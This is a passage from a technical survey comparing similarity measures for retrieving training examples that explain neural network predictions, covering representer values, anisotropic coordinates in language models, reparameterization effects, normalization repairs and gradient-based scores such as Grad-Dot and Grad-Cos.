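The strongest argument for the dot product is that the network computes its class scores with it. If h is the query's last-hidden-layer vector and w_c holds the output weights for class c, the score for that class is w_c·h plus a constant. Ignoring that constant, doubling the length of h changes scores of 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0, which raises the probability of the first class from 0.84 to 0.98. Cosine similarity can't distinguish the two vectors because they point in the same direction.

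Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, take this further by writing the output weights in terms of the training examples. Suppose that training minimises the average loss over n examples plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared output weights. Let L_i be the loss on training example i, h_i its last-hidden-layer vector and s_c the score for class c. At a minimum, the derivative with respect to w_c is zero:

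(1/n) Σ_i (∂L_i/∂s_c) h_i + 2λ w_c = 0

Solving for the output weights gives

w_c = Σ_i α_ic h_i, where α_ic = −(1/(2λn)) ∂L_i/∂s_c

The dot product of both sides with the query's vector is the class score:

w_c·h = Σ_i α_ic (h_i·h)

The score is a weighted sum of the dot products between the query and all the training examples. Yeh and colleagues call each term in this sum a representer value. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the label. If p_ic is the probability of class c for training example i, the weight α_ic is (1 − p_ic)/(2λn) for examples labelled c and −p_ic/(2λn) for all others.

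The result holds under three conditions:

- The output layer must be linear.
- Training must include the penalty on its weights, with λ above zero.
- Those weights must have settled precisely at a point where the derivative is zero, although not necessarily at the best possible minimum.

The earlier layers can have any form. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the need for a penalty limits the method to a particular kind of model. It also lists the method's use of only the final layer's representation as a drawback.

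For a network that doesn't meet the conditions, Yeh and colleagues keep the earlier layers and fit a new output layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the network's original probabilities. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR10, this took less than a minute, and the correlation between the original and reconstructed probabilities was almost 1. Because the new layer is fitted to the original network's output, the weight α_ic reflects the remaining gap between the two sets of probabilities rather than the error on the training label.

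### Why the weights cannot be dropped

Ranking by the plain dot product h_i·h amounts to giving every training example the same weight. The sum would then be the same for every class, because only the weights depend on the class c, and the network would score "cat" and "dog" equally.

Suppose three training photos contribute to the "cat" score of a query. The weights below omit the common factor 1/(2λn).

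| Training photo | Label | Predicted probability of cat | Dot product with query | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | Cat | 0.99 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Unusual cat | Cat | 0.40 | 8 | 0.60 | 4.8 |
| Cat-like dog | Dog | 0.50 | 15 | −0.50 | −7.5 |

The plain dot product ranks the typical cat first and the dog second. Yet the typical cat contributes almost nothing to the score, the unusual cat contributes the most, and the dog lowers it.

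The weights also tend to counteract length. Suppose the vector for a cat in the training set becomes twice as long, doubling its logits from 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0. Its dot product with the query also doubles, but its error falls from 0.16 to 0.02, so its contribution drops to about a quarter. The long, confidently classified examples that the plain dot product ranks highly therefore often contribute little to this sum.

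Yeh and colleagues show how negative weights can help explain a network's mistakes. A network for classifying animals misclassified 15 of 181 test photos of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training photos were among the strongest negative examples for all 12. They contained antelopes but had labels such as "zebra" and "elephant" because they also contained those animals. A plain similarity search might find the same four photos, but the results would appear as support for the prediction instead of as evidence against "antelope".

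The weights can also be used to find wrong labels without a similarity score. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset of cars and horses, then checked the examples in order of the absolute value of their weights. They found about as many wrong labels as with influence functions, which estimate the effect of each training example, and the model was more accurate after retraining on the corrected data.

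High class-test rates would not be evidence in favour of representer values, though, because the top example has the predicted class by construction if no activation is negative and the original training labels are used. The dot products are then non-negative too, so only examples labelled c can contribute positively to the score for class c.

The decomposition also describes only the model's final weights. With 16 numbers per vector and 5,000 training examples, infinitely many weighted sums give the same w_c, and the penalty and the loss determine which one the decomposition uses. Removing an example and retraining would change the other examples' weights in the sum, and usually their representations too, so subtracting the removed example's term from the old score doesn't predict the new one.

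*NObSP* (2026) also takes the predicted class into account. For each input, it computes a vector of contributions to that class, then retrieves the training examples whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. This compares how the network arrives at a class score, whereas comparing activations directly counts every unit, even those the output layer ignores for that class. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) group representer values with gradient-based methods rather than with the three similarity scores, which makes sense because the weight in each value is a derivative of the loss.

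## When a few coordinates dominate a representation

Cosine similarity did well on the small networks because it ignores the norm, which often made retrieval by dot product worse. On language models, it can fail when one or two coordinates are much larger than the others, because they largely determine a vector's direction and the rest of the representation has little effect on the score.

### How one coordinate can decide the angle

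Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, qᵢbᵢ / (‖q‖ ‖b‖), so a very large coordinate can contribute nearly all of the total. The effect on the ranking depends on whether that coordinate varies between examples.

Suppose the dominant coordinate is a shared offset, with nearly the same value in every vector. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) have cosine similarities of 1, 0 and −1 with (1, 0). If every vector gets a third coordinate of 10, the similarities become 1, 0.990 and 0.980. Unrelated and even opposite vectors now look almost identical, but their ranking is unchanged. In general, if the offset c is large and r and s hold the other coordinates of two vectors, the cosine similarity is about 1 − ‖r − s‖² / (2c²), so it ranks examples approximately by Euclidean distance over the other coordinates. That may be a sensible ranking, although the scores are misleadingly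 high.

A large coordinate that varies does more harm. Suppose the query is (10, 1, 0) and the candidates are A = (3, 1, 0) and B = (10, 0, 1). A matches the query in the last two coordinates and B matches it only in the first, but all three measures favour B. Its cosine similarity to the query is 0.990, compared with 0.975 for A. Its dot product is 100, compared with 31, and its squared Euclidean distance is 2, compared with 49.

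Representations are anisotropic if a few directions hold most of their variance. Some papers instead call representations anisotropic if random pairs have a high average cosine similarity, which a shared offset alone can produce. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, separated the two effects using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They calculated each coordinate's share of the average cosine similarity. Then they removed the coordinate with the largest share and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining coordinates could explain.

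| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% |

Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, has no dominant coordinate. In GPT-2, the largest coordinate acts mostly as an offset, since the other coordinates still explain most of the variation. But removing the top three lowers the explained variation to 23%. In BERT, one of 768 coordinates determines nearly all the differences in similarity.

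Averaging over tokens can make the problem worse. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found activations of about 2,000 at the first token of LLaMA2-7B, compared with a median of about 0.2. An average over 100 tokens would still have a value of about 20 in that coordinate, whatever the passage was about. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that essentially any two words, even random ones, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 until the researchers left the first token out of the average. Sun and colleagues found that these extreme values shrink in the last few layers, so a search that uses middle-layer activations is more at risk.

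The largest coordinates usually dominate less in recent models than in GPT-2. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate accounts for about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five account for about 19%. In a vector of 4,096 equally variable coordinates, each would account for about 0.02%.

### Nineteen encoders and nineteen scores

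*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested when another score does better than cosine similarity. It compared 19 scores on 19 encoders with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. An encoder is a model that turns a text into one vector. For sentence pairs from seven datasets, the study computed the Spearman correlation between each score and the datasets' labels for similarity, paraphrase or entailment. It classed an encoder as anisotropic if its most variable coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. Nine encoders were anisotropic, and the other ten were well spread.

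The table gives each score's average correlation minus that of cosine similarity, which was 0.324 on the anisotropic encoders and 0.602 on the others.

| Score | Anisotropic encoders | Well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two vectors | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra distance | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Manhattan (L1) distance | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.006 | 0.000 |
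| Dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |

On the well-spread encoders, even the best alternative for each encoder and dataset beat cosine similarity by only 0.001 on average, so replacing it there has no practical benefit. The dot product was the worst of all 19 scores, averaging 0.082 below cosine similarity across all the encoders.

The scores that gain on anisotropic encoders all limit the effect of a single coordinate. The rank score replaces each value with its rank within its own vector, so a very large value counts only as the highest rank. Manhattan distance adds up absolute differences, so a difference of 10 counts ten times as much as a difference of 1, whereas in squared Euclidean distance it counts a hundred times as much. Canberra distance divides each absolute difference by the sum of the two absolute values, so no coordinate can add more than 1.

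GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between random sentences. Across all the encoders, the largest coordinate's share of the variance had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain from the best alternative to cosine similarity. Vector length did not explain the gain, which hardly changed when Parupudi scaled every vector to length one. Training for cosine similarity did not explain it either. Other scores did better than cosine on E5-Mistral, which is anisotropic despite such training, but not on multilingual BERT, which is well spread without it.

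A high average cosine similarity is a less informative sign that a few coordinates dominate. Pairs of random sentences have an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 in E5-large, but its largest coordinate accounts for only 0.2% of the variance, and cosine similarity works well on it. This is consistent with the embeddings sharing an offset, which raises every score without necessarily making the ranking worse.

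Parupudi's experiments measured sentence similarity and involved no predictions to explain or training examples to retrieve. The results still matter for explanations because some explanation methods apply the same formulas to the same kinds of vectors. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of tracing a language model's output to its training data, one of which takes the dot product of final-layer vectors at the last token. Parupudi also used last-token vectors for two Qwen2.5 models, and in both a single coordinate accounted for 14% to 15% of the variance. If the same is true of the models that Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned, a poor ranking by this method may be due to the dot product rather than to hidden representations in general.

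### Removing the dominant directions

To test whether dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi found the directions with the most variance and removed them by setting every vector's component along them to zero. On the nine anisotropic encoders, removing one direction raised the average correlation for cosine similarity from 0.324 to 0.364 and shrank the advantage of the best alternative score by 38%. Removing ten raised the correlation to 0.417 and shrank the advantage by 87%.

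To check whether removing any ten directions would have this effect, Parupudi also removed ten at random and averaged the results over five draws per encoder. That reduced the advantage by only 10%, from 0.055 to 0.049. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered the correlation for cosine similarity by 0.014, so those directions held useful information.

This is good evidence that the dominant directions themselves are the problem, but Parupudi acknowledges that it is not proof, because removing a direction also removes any information it contains. Removing them is also only a partial fix, since 0.417 is still well below the 0.602 of the well-spread encoders.

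### The scale of a coordinate can be arbitrary

Whether a coordinate dominates depends on its scale, and a network's predictions don't always determine that scale. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and satisfies ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z) for any positive constant k. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by k therefore multiplies its activation by k. If we also divide its outgoing weights by k, the next layer receives the same sums, and the network's outputs don't change.

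But the nearest training example can change. For example, dividing the first unit's activation by 4 turns the query q = (2, 1) into (0.5, 1), the training vector B = (2, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.5), and the training vector P = (1, 1) into (0.25, 1).

| | B before | P before | B after | P after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | **0.976** | 0.949 | 0.949 | **0.976** |
| Dot product | **4.5** | 3 | 0.75 | **1.125** |
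| Squared distance | **0.25** | 1 | 0.25 | **0.0625** |

All three scores rank B first before the change and P first after it. If the first unit's outgoing weight to the "cat" score was 3, it is now 12, and the query still contributes 6 through that unit. The two networks make identical predictions for every input, even though the scores retrieve different training examples to explain the query's prediction.

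Steck and colleagues derived the same problem for linear recommender models. Let X be a table with one row per user and one column per item, showing which items each user has consumed. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where each row of B is the vector for one item. One common way to train it is to minimise

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This depends on A and B only through the product ABᵀ. Let D be any diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ gives

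(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

Changing D therefore changes the item vectors but not the model's predictions or its training objective. The dot products between the unnormalised item vectors are the entries of BD⁻²Bᵀ, which depend on D, as do the cosine similarities. If the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine similarity between every two different items zero, even though the recommendations stay the same.

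Steck and colleagues note that dot products between a user and an item are unique, because the model uses them to make predictions. This uniqueness doesn't extend to explanations, because comparing a query's representation with a training example's is like comparing two items, and dot products between items change with D too.

How a model is trained can fix the scale. With the penalty λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²) instead, Steck and colleagues show that the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosine similarity. A penalty on squared weights does something similar in a ReLU network. If a unit's incoming weights have norm a and its outgoing weights have norm b, rescaling by k changes their part of the penalty to k²a² + b²/k², which is smallest when the rescaled norms are equal. But a unique scale isn't necessarily a good one for finding similar examples, and Steck and colleagues leave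 that question open.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measures how much such changes can alter a search. Cain multiplied the last-hidden-layer vectors of a small CIFAR10 network by an invertible matrix and the output weights by its inverse, which left every prediction unchanged. On average, about eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours remained (a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.72). With a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of images.

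These matrices can mix coordinates, which rescaling individual ReLU units can't do, so the 37% doesn't directly estimate the effect of rescaling. It also doesn't measure how much networks from ordinary training runs differ.

### Rotations in language models

Each layer of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, adds its output to a running vector. In many transformers, one can rotate this vector and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing the model's output. Rotation preserves cosine similarity, dot product and Euclidean distance, but it changes the values, ranks and variances of individual coordinates. A rank score or a search over standardised coordinates can therefore return different examples for two versions of a model that produce the same output.

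Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested a similar coordinate-based method, which judges whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence for an answer. Across five models, rotations that preserved the output changed a median of 26% of these judgements. Rerunning the method with a new random seed changed none of 1,200 judgements. The rotations changed alternative measures built from dot products by less than one ten-millionth. Karasan cites a practical use of such rotations in QuaRot, a compression method that inserts them into a model and absorbs them into its weights. A rank score could therefore give a user different explanations after such compression, even if the predictions stayed the same.

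Transformers have arbitrary coordinate scales too. A normalisation step before the output multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and one can move these factors into the output weights without changing any prediction. The cosine similarities between last-layer vectors therefore depend on whether one reads the vectors before or after the multiplication. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) traces the dominant last-layer coordinates partly to large values in this normalisation step, so some of their dominance may depend on where a model stores its scaling factors.

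### Repairs

Several methods limit dominant coordinates before or during a search. The methods in the first four rows below use statistics from the training examples to prepare the vectors for cosine similarity. The last column, derived from the formulas, lists the changes that cannot affect the resulting ranking.

| Repair | Procedure | Unaffected by |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtract the mean vector | Rotation |
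| Standardising | Centre, then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | Rescaling of units |
| Removing top directions | Centre, then delete the directions with the most variance | Rotation |
| Whitening | Centre, then rescale so that every direction has equal variance | Both |
| Rank score | Compare the order of the coordinates within each vector | Neither |

Centring removes an offset shared by all the vectors. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), it lowered the cosine similarity between successive average representations from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39, so much of the apparent similarity came from a common direction. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), a baseline regression explained 57% of the variance in similarities between hidden states with centring and 49% without it. The mean subtracted has to be that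 of the whole dataset. Parupudi tested a score that instead subtracts each vector's own average from its coordinates, and it ranked pairs almost exactly as cosine similarity did.

Centring doesn't reduce variance, so it can't help with a coordinate that varies too much. Timkey and van Schijndel tested all the repairs except whitening, measuring how well the resulting similarities matched people's ratings of word pairs. Centring helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have exceptionally high variance. Standardising worked best, with consistent gains everywhere except in BERT's early layers. The rank score helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardising did.

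Timkey and van Schijndel found no significant improvement from removing any number of top directions in GPT-2's final layer, but Parupudi found that removing ten almost eliminated the advantage of other scores on GPT-2. One study compared words and the other compared sentences, which may explain the difference. The number of directions to remove needs testing for each model.

Whitening is the only fix that gives the same ranking after both rescaling and rotation, and Cain recommends it as a standard choice of coordinates. But it can amplify noise. In Cain's digit network, the variances along different directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening would stretch the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. Standardising can also amplify noise, though less severely, in both hidden units and table columns.

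Whitened vectors can also help explain a match. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, rotated whitened word vectors to make their coordinates as independent as possible. The cosine similarity of "ultraviolet" and "light" was 0.485, of which 0.296 came from one coordinate associated with words about the spectrum. Before the rotation the total was the same, but no coordinate contributed nearly as much. Such a breakdown could show a user what two examples have in common.

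Other distortions may survive these repairs. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine similarity between BERT vectors underestimates the similarity of frequent words. For the most frequent words, people judged 54% of pairs to have the same meaning, whereas a cosine threshold classified 25% that way. A linear correction for frequency barely helped to predict human ratings. Training examples about common subjects might therefore rank too low.

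### When the model uses what the repair removes

If the model relies on the dominant coordinates, a search without them may retrieve examples that look more sensible but have less to do with the prediction.

Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured the change in the models' predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect. Later experiments found large effects in other models. Macocco and colleagues set all the dominant last-layer coordinates of eight newer models to zero together, and Sun and colleagues changed a few extreme activations. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned models on five yes-or-no language tasks, then tried to predict the answers from the single most variable coordinate.

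| Model | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | Zero 38 dominant coordinates | Next-token accuracy | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-12B | Zero 36 dominant coordinates | Next-token accuracy | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Gemma-9B | Zero 6 dominant coordinates | Next-token accuracy | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zero the extreme activations | Average accuracy on five tasks | 68.95% | 36.75% |
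| LLaMA2-7B | Set them to their averages | Average accuracy on five tasks | 68.95% | 68.94% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Use one coordinate only | Average score on five tasks | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Use one coordinate only | Average score on five tasks | 83.6% | 69.4% |

The two LLaMA2-7B results show that a coordinate can be essential to a model but useless for comparing examples. The extreme values the model depends on are nearly the same for every input, so they can't distinguish one example from another. Centring removes them from the comparison with almost no downside.

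Macocco and colleagues found that the dominant coordinates in Qwen-14B and Pythia-12B push the models towards predicting frequent tokens such as "the", and that the other coordinates outweigh them when a rarer word fits. A search for training examples that explain a prediction of "the" should probably keep the dominant coordinates, but when the model predicts a rare word, they are more likely to obscure the reasons for the prediction.

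The conflict is sharpest in fine-tuned GPT-2. On a sentiment task, applying a threshold to one coordinate classified 91.7% of texts correctly, compared with 91.8% for the full model. A search without that coordinate might match a favourable film review with an unfavourable one of the same film, while a search dominated by it would find a review with the same verdict, but perhaps on an unrelated subject. This resembles the trade-off between class and subclass in the small networks.

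Removing top directions is especially risky for classifiers. The differences between ten class means span at most nine directions, and if training has gathered each class around its own mean, these directions hold most of the variance. Removing the top ten directions, as Parupudi did with text encoders, could then remove the information that determines the class.

Correcting a similarity score for dominant coordinates doesn't necessarily make it less faithful to the model. Madsen and colleagues call for similarity under the model's own encoder, which could be a reason to leave the representation as it is. But the encoder determines only the vectors. Comparing them by cosine similarity is still a choice, and the rescaling example shows that the model's predictions don't determine the result.

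To check a repair, a developer can use the intervention that Sun and colleagues used, setting the coordinates or directions that the repair would remove to their average values inside the model, and then run the queries again. If the predictions hardly change, they depended little on how examples differ in those directions, and the search can ignore those differences. If many predictions change, the repair would hide part of what the user wants explained.

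## Comparing loss gradients

Unlike a hidden-layer representation, a loss gradient also depends on the example's label and the size of the prediction error. Some errors are far larger than others, so gradients differ greatly in norm, which makes the choice between the dot product and cosine similarity important.

### From a training step to a score

Let g_q be the loss gradient of the query, labelled with the predicted class, and g_b the loss gradient of a training example. A small training step on that example, with learning rate η, changes the parameters by −η g_b and, to a first approximation, changes the query's loss by −η g_q·g_b. Grad-Dot is the dot product g_q·g_b, so a higher score means the step would lower the query's loss more. Grad-Cos is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It compares steps of equal length, and gives the drop in the query's loss as a fraction of the largest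 drop that a step of that length could achieve.

Seldon's *Similarity*, the documentation of a software library, derives another version by fixing how much the step changes the training example's own loss. The score is then g_q·g_b / ‖g_b‖², which favours short gradients because halving the norm doubles the score. If the step instead changes the query's loss by a fixed amount, the denominator is ‖g_q‖². This is the same for every training example, so the ranking matches Grad-Dot's.

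Some scores multiply the gradients by a matrix first:

- The influence function of Koh and Liang (2017) is the dot product of the gradients after multiplication by H^(−1/2), where H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the average training loss.
- Relative influence, from Barshan and colleagues (2020), is the cosine similarity of those same reweighted gradients.
- The Fisher kernel, from Khanna and colleagues (2019), is the dot product after multiplication by I^(−1/2), where I, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities depend on its parameters.

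The reweighting removes the effect of an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant k and dividing its outgoing weights by k doesn't change the predictions, but it divides the loss derivatives for the incoming weights by k and multiplies those for the outgoing weights by k. This can change how Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos rank examples. The reweighted scores stay the same because H and I change in a way that cancels these factors.

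### Errors multiplied by representations

For a single softmax layer, the gradient splits into an error and an input. Suppose the logits are Wx, with no constant terms. Let the residual r be the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The gradient for the weights of class c is r_c x. For two examples, summing over the classes gives

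g·g′ = Σ_c (r_c x)·(r′_c x′) = (r·r′)(x·x′)

The norm of g is ‖r‖ ‖x‖, so dividing by both norms gives

Grad-Cos = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

Hanawa and colleagues derived this for logistic regression. The same algebra applies to the output layer of a deep network, with the last-hidden-layer vector as x. If we use only that layer's gradients, Grad-Cos is the cosine similarity of the two examples' last-hidden-layer vectors times a factor that compares their errors. If the layer has constant terms, they act as weights on an extra input fixed at 1.

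The error factor depends heavily on the labels. With the classes cat, dog and frog, in that order, two photos labelled "cat" with residuals (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) have a residual cosine of 0.996. The first photo and one labelled "dog" with residual (0.2, −0.3, 0.1) have a residual cosine of −0.79. A residual is never positive for the labelled class and never negative for the others, so two examples with the same label can't have a negative residual cosine.

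Suppose the query is a photo that the network classifies as "dog", with residual (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and all the last-hidden-layer vectors have length one. One training photo shows a cat but is labeled "dog". The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for this photo, so its residual is (0.9, −0.95, 0.05).

| Training photo | Residual | Norm of residual | Cosine of hidden layers | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
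|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (0.3, −0.4, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.9 | 0.171 | **0.896** |
| Cat labelled "dog" | (0.9, −0.95, 0.05) | 1.31 | 0.5 | **0.235** | 0.480 |
| Cat labelled "cat" | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.37 | 0.5 | −0.055 | −0.393 |

The mislabelled cat ranks first under Grad-Dot because its residual is more than twice as long as the typical dog's. It ranks first only for queries that the network labels "dog". For a cat query with residual (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the residual dot product is −0.455, so the mislabelled cat ranks near the bottom even though it shows a cat.

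*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) found the same effect on handwritten digits with deliberately corrupted labels. Without normalisation, a strongly supporting example for a 5 could be a "fake 5", another digit mislabelled as a 5. With all gradients scaled to length one, the top three supporting examples were 5s in a similar style of handwriting.

Grad-Dot can also retrieve an example whose label differs from the prediction. Suppose the network confidently labels a query "cat", with residual (−0.01, 0.002, 0.008) for cat, dog and frog, so "frog" gets most of the remaining probability. A training photo labelled "dog" that the network classifies as a frog, with residual (0, −0.95, 0.95), has a residual dot product of 0.0057 with the query. A typical cat photo, with residual (−0.01, 0.005, 0.005), has a dot product of 0.00015, about 38 times smaller. The network gives both the query and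 the dog photo too much probability of "frog", and the dog photo's large error makes their dot product large. The residual cosine is higher for the cat photo (0.94) than for the dog photo (0.33).

In a fully connected network, every layer's weight gradient splits in the same way, so Grad-Dot over all the weights is a sum over the layers. Each layer contributes the dot product of the two examples' inputs to that layer, multiplied by the dot product of their error signals there. Grad-Dot therefore compares representations throughout the network, as the all-layer representation does, but weights each layer's contribution by the errors.

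### Class and subclass results

Hanawa and colleagues report these average success rates for gradient scores:

| Score | Form | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | Cosine similarity | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Relative influence | Cosine similarity | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Grad-Dot | Dot product | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Influence function | Dot product | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Fisher kernel | Dot product | 22.6% | 18.0% |

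Both cosine scores beat all three dot-product scores on both tests. The retrieved headlines from AGNews show what a user would see:

| Score | Kerry's lead in a California poll (World) | People not eligible for Google's share sale (Sci/Tech) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | Bush's two-point lead over Kerry (World) | Google's response to a controversy in China (Sci/Tech) |
| Grad-Dot | A trial adjourned until November (World) | The week in gaming (Sci/Tech) |
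| Influence function | The death of a Greek judo athlete (Sports) | Matching wits on politics (Sports) |
| Fisher kernel | Linux's latest moneymaker (Business) | A tape urging attacks on oil (Business) |

Grad-Dot's average conceals a pattern. On the class test, it does worst on the most accurate models:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, CIFAR10 | 35% | 100% | 100% |
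| Convolutional network, CIFAR10 | 72% | 71% | 99% |
| Three-layer network, Vehicle | 77% | 90% | 100% |
| Bi-LSTM, AGNews | 80% | 76% | 100% |
| Bi-LSTM, TREC | 86% | 49% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR10 | 89% | 26% | 99% |
| Logistic regression, Segment | 97% | 55% | 100% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 98% | 30% | 99% |
| Three-layer network, Segment | 98% | 30% | 97% |

The other four logistic regressions, with accuracies between 77% and 92%, pass for 87% to 100% of queries with Grad-Dot. The likely reason for the difference is that an accurate model fits most of its training examples closely, so their residuals are tiny, while the few it gets wrong have large ones. The residual (−0.01, 0.005, 0.005) has a norm of about 0.012, and the mislabelled cat's residual is 107 times as long. By the inequality on norms, a gradient that much longer can outrank a perfectly aligned one from almost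 any angle below 90°. A poor model has large residuals everywhere, so none stands out. If this is right, Grad-Dot becomes less suitable as models improve.

The plots of gradient norms support this explanation. For the convolutional network on CIFAR10, Hanawa and colleagues plotted the distribution of norms for all the training photos together with the norms of the photos each score retrieved. Few photos had very large norms, but Grad-Dot, the influence function and the Fisher kernel retrieved only those photos. Grad-Cos did not favor them.

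### Replacing the dot product

If large norms cause the failures, a score that doesn't increase with the norm should do better on the same vectors. In an appendix, outside their main comparison, Hanawa and colleagues replaced the dot product with cosine similarity and with Euclidean distance. Each cell in the table below gives the class rate, then the subclass rate. The averages for Euclidean distance and for the cosine version of the Fisher kernel come from the published results for single models.

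| Vectors | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 70%, 40% | 99.6%, 75% | 98%, 69% |
| Gradients reweighted by H | 37%, 31% | 78%, 66% | 74%, 60% |
| Gradients reweighted by I | 23%, 18% | 96%, 71% | 90%, 65% |

The Fisher kernel was the worst of the original scores, but this change alone makes it one of the best. This is strong evidence that the poor results came from the score rather than the gradients.

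The influence function is harder to fix. On the two CIFAR10 models for which it was computed, its class rate stays at 12% to 14% whether cosine similarity or Euclidean distance replaces the dot product, barely above the 10% expected by chance. Grad-Cos passes for 99% or more of queries on the same models, so the problem there must be the reweighting by H^(−1/2). This reweighting stretches the directions in which the loss is nearly flat, much as whitening stretches the weakest directions of a representation, so it may mostly amplify noise.

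Euclidean distance also does poorly on plain gradients when all of the top ten examples must have the right class. On the MNIST convolutional network, 57% of queries pass with Euclidean distance and 95% with Grad-Cos. On the Segment network, the rates are 43% and 84%. When a prediction is confident, the query's gradient is close to zero. Every training example that the network fits well also has a gradient close to zero, whatever its class, so many examples from other classes are near the query.

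### How much the labels contribute

Hanawa and colleagues investigated why Grad-Cos does so well on the class test. For each CIFAR10 query, they drew one training photo of the same class and one of a different class, and computed both Grad-Cos and the residual cosine. The residual cosine was essential for telling same-class photos from different-class ones, even in a deep network.

In the subclass test, the residual cosine alone does no better than chance because it gives the same score to every example in the right merged class. With two merged classes, every residual is a multiple of (−1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on the label, so the cosine is exactly 1 for two examples with the same merged label and −1 for two with different labels.

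For logistic regression, this means that Grad-Cos is a raw-input search filtered by label. If no input is negative, and apart from the effect of constant terms, it ranks the examples that share the query's merged label by the cosine similarity of their raw inputs to the query's, and puts all others below them. Any gain over the unfiltered search must therefore come from the labels. Grad-Cos raises the subclass rate from 53% to 72% on AGNews and from 81% to 87% on TREC.

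The deep networks are a better test of what gradients add. On the seven networks, Grad-Cos averages about 72%, slightly below the 73.8% for cosine similarity between all-layer representations, even though the latter doesn't use the labels. The published average for Grad-Cos is 75.3%, but it covers all thirteen pairings of model and dataset, so it can't be compared directly with the 73.8%.

| Network and dataset | Last hidden layer, cosine | All layers, cosine | Grad-Cos |
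|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 89% | 98% | 97% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR10 | 32% | 71% | 54% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR10 | 33% | 50% | 43% |
| Bi-LSTM, TREC | 75% | 77% | 81% |
| Bi-LSTM, AGNews | 54% | 59% | 65% |
| Three-layer network, Vehicle | 68% | 67% | 82% |
| Three-layer network, Segment | 93% | 94% | 81% |

Grad-Cos does better on the text networks and on Vehicle, but worse on the image networks and on Segment. A fair comparison would restrict the all-layer search to training examples with the predicted label, which could only raise its subclass rate. Hanawa and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their results don't show that gradients capture finer similarities than representations do.

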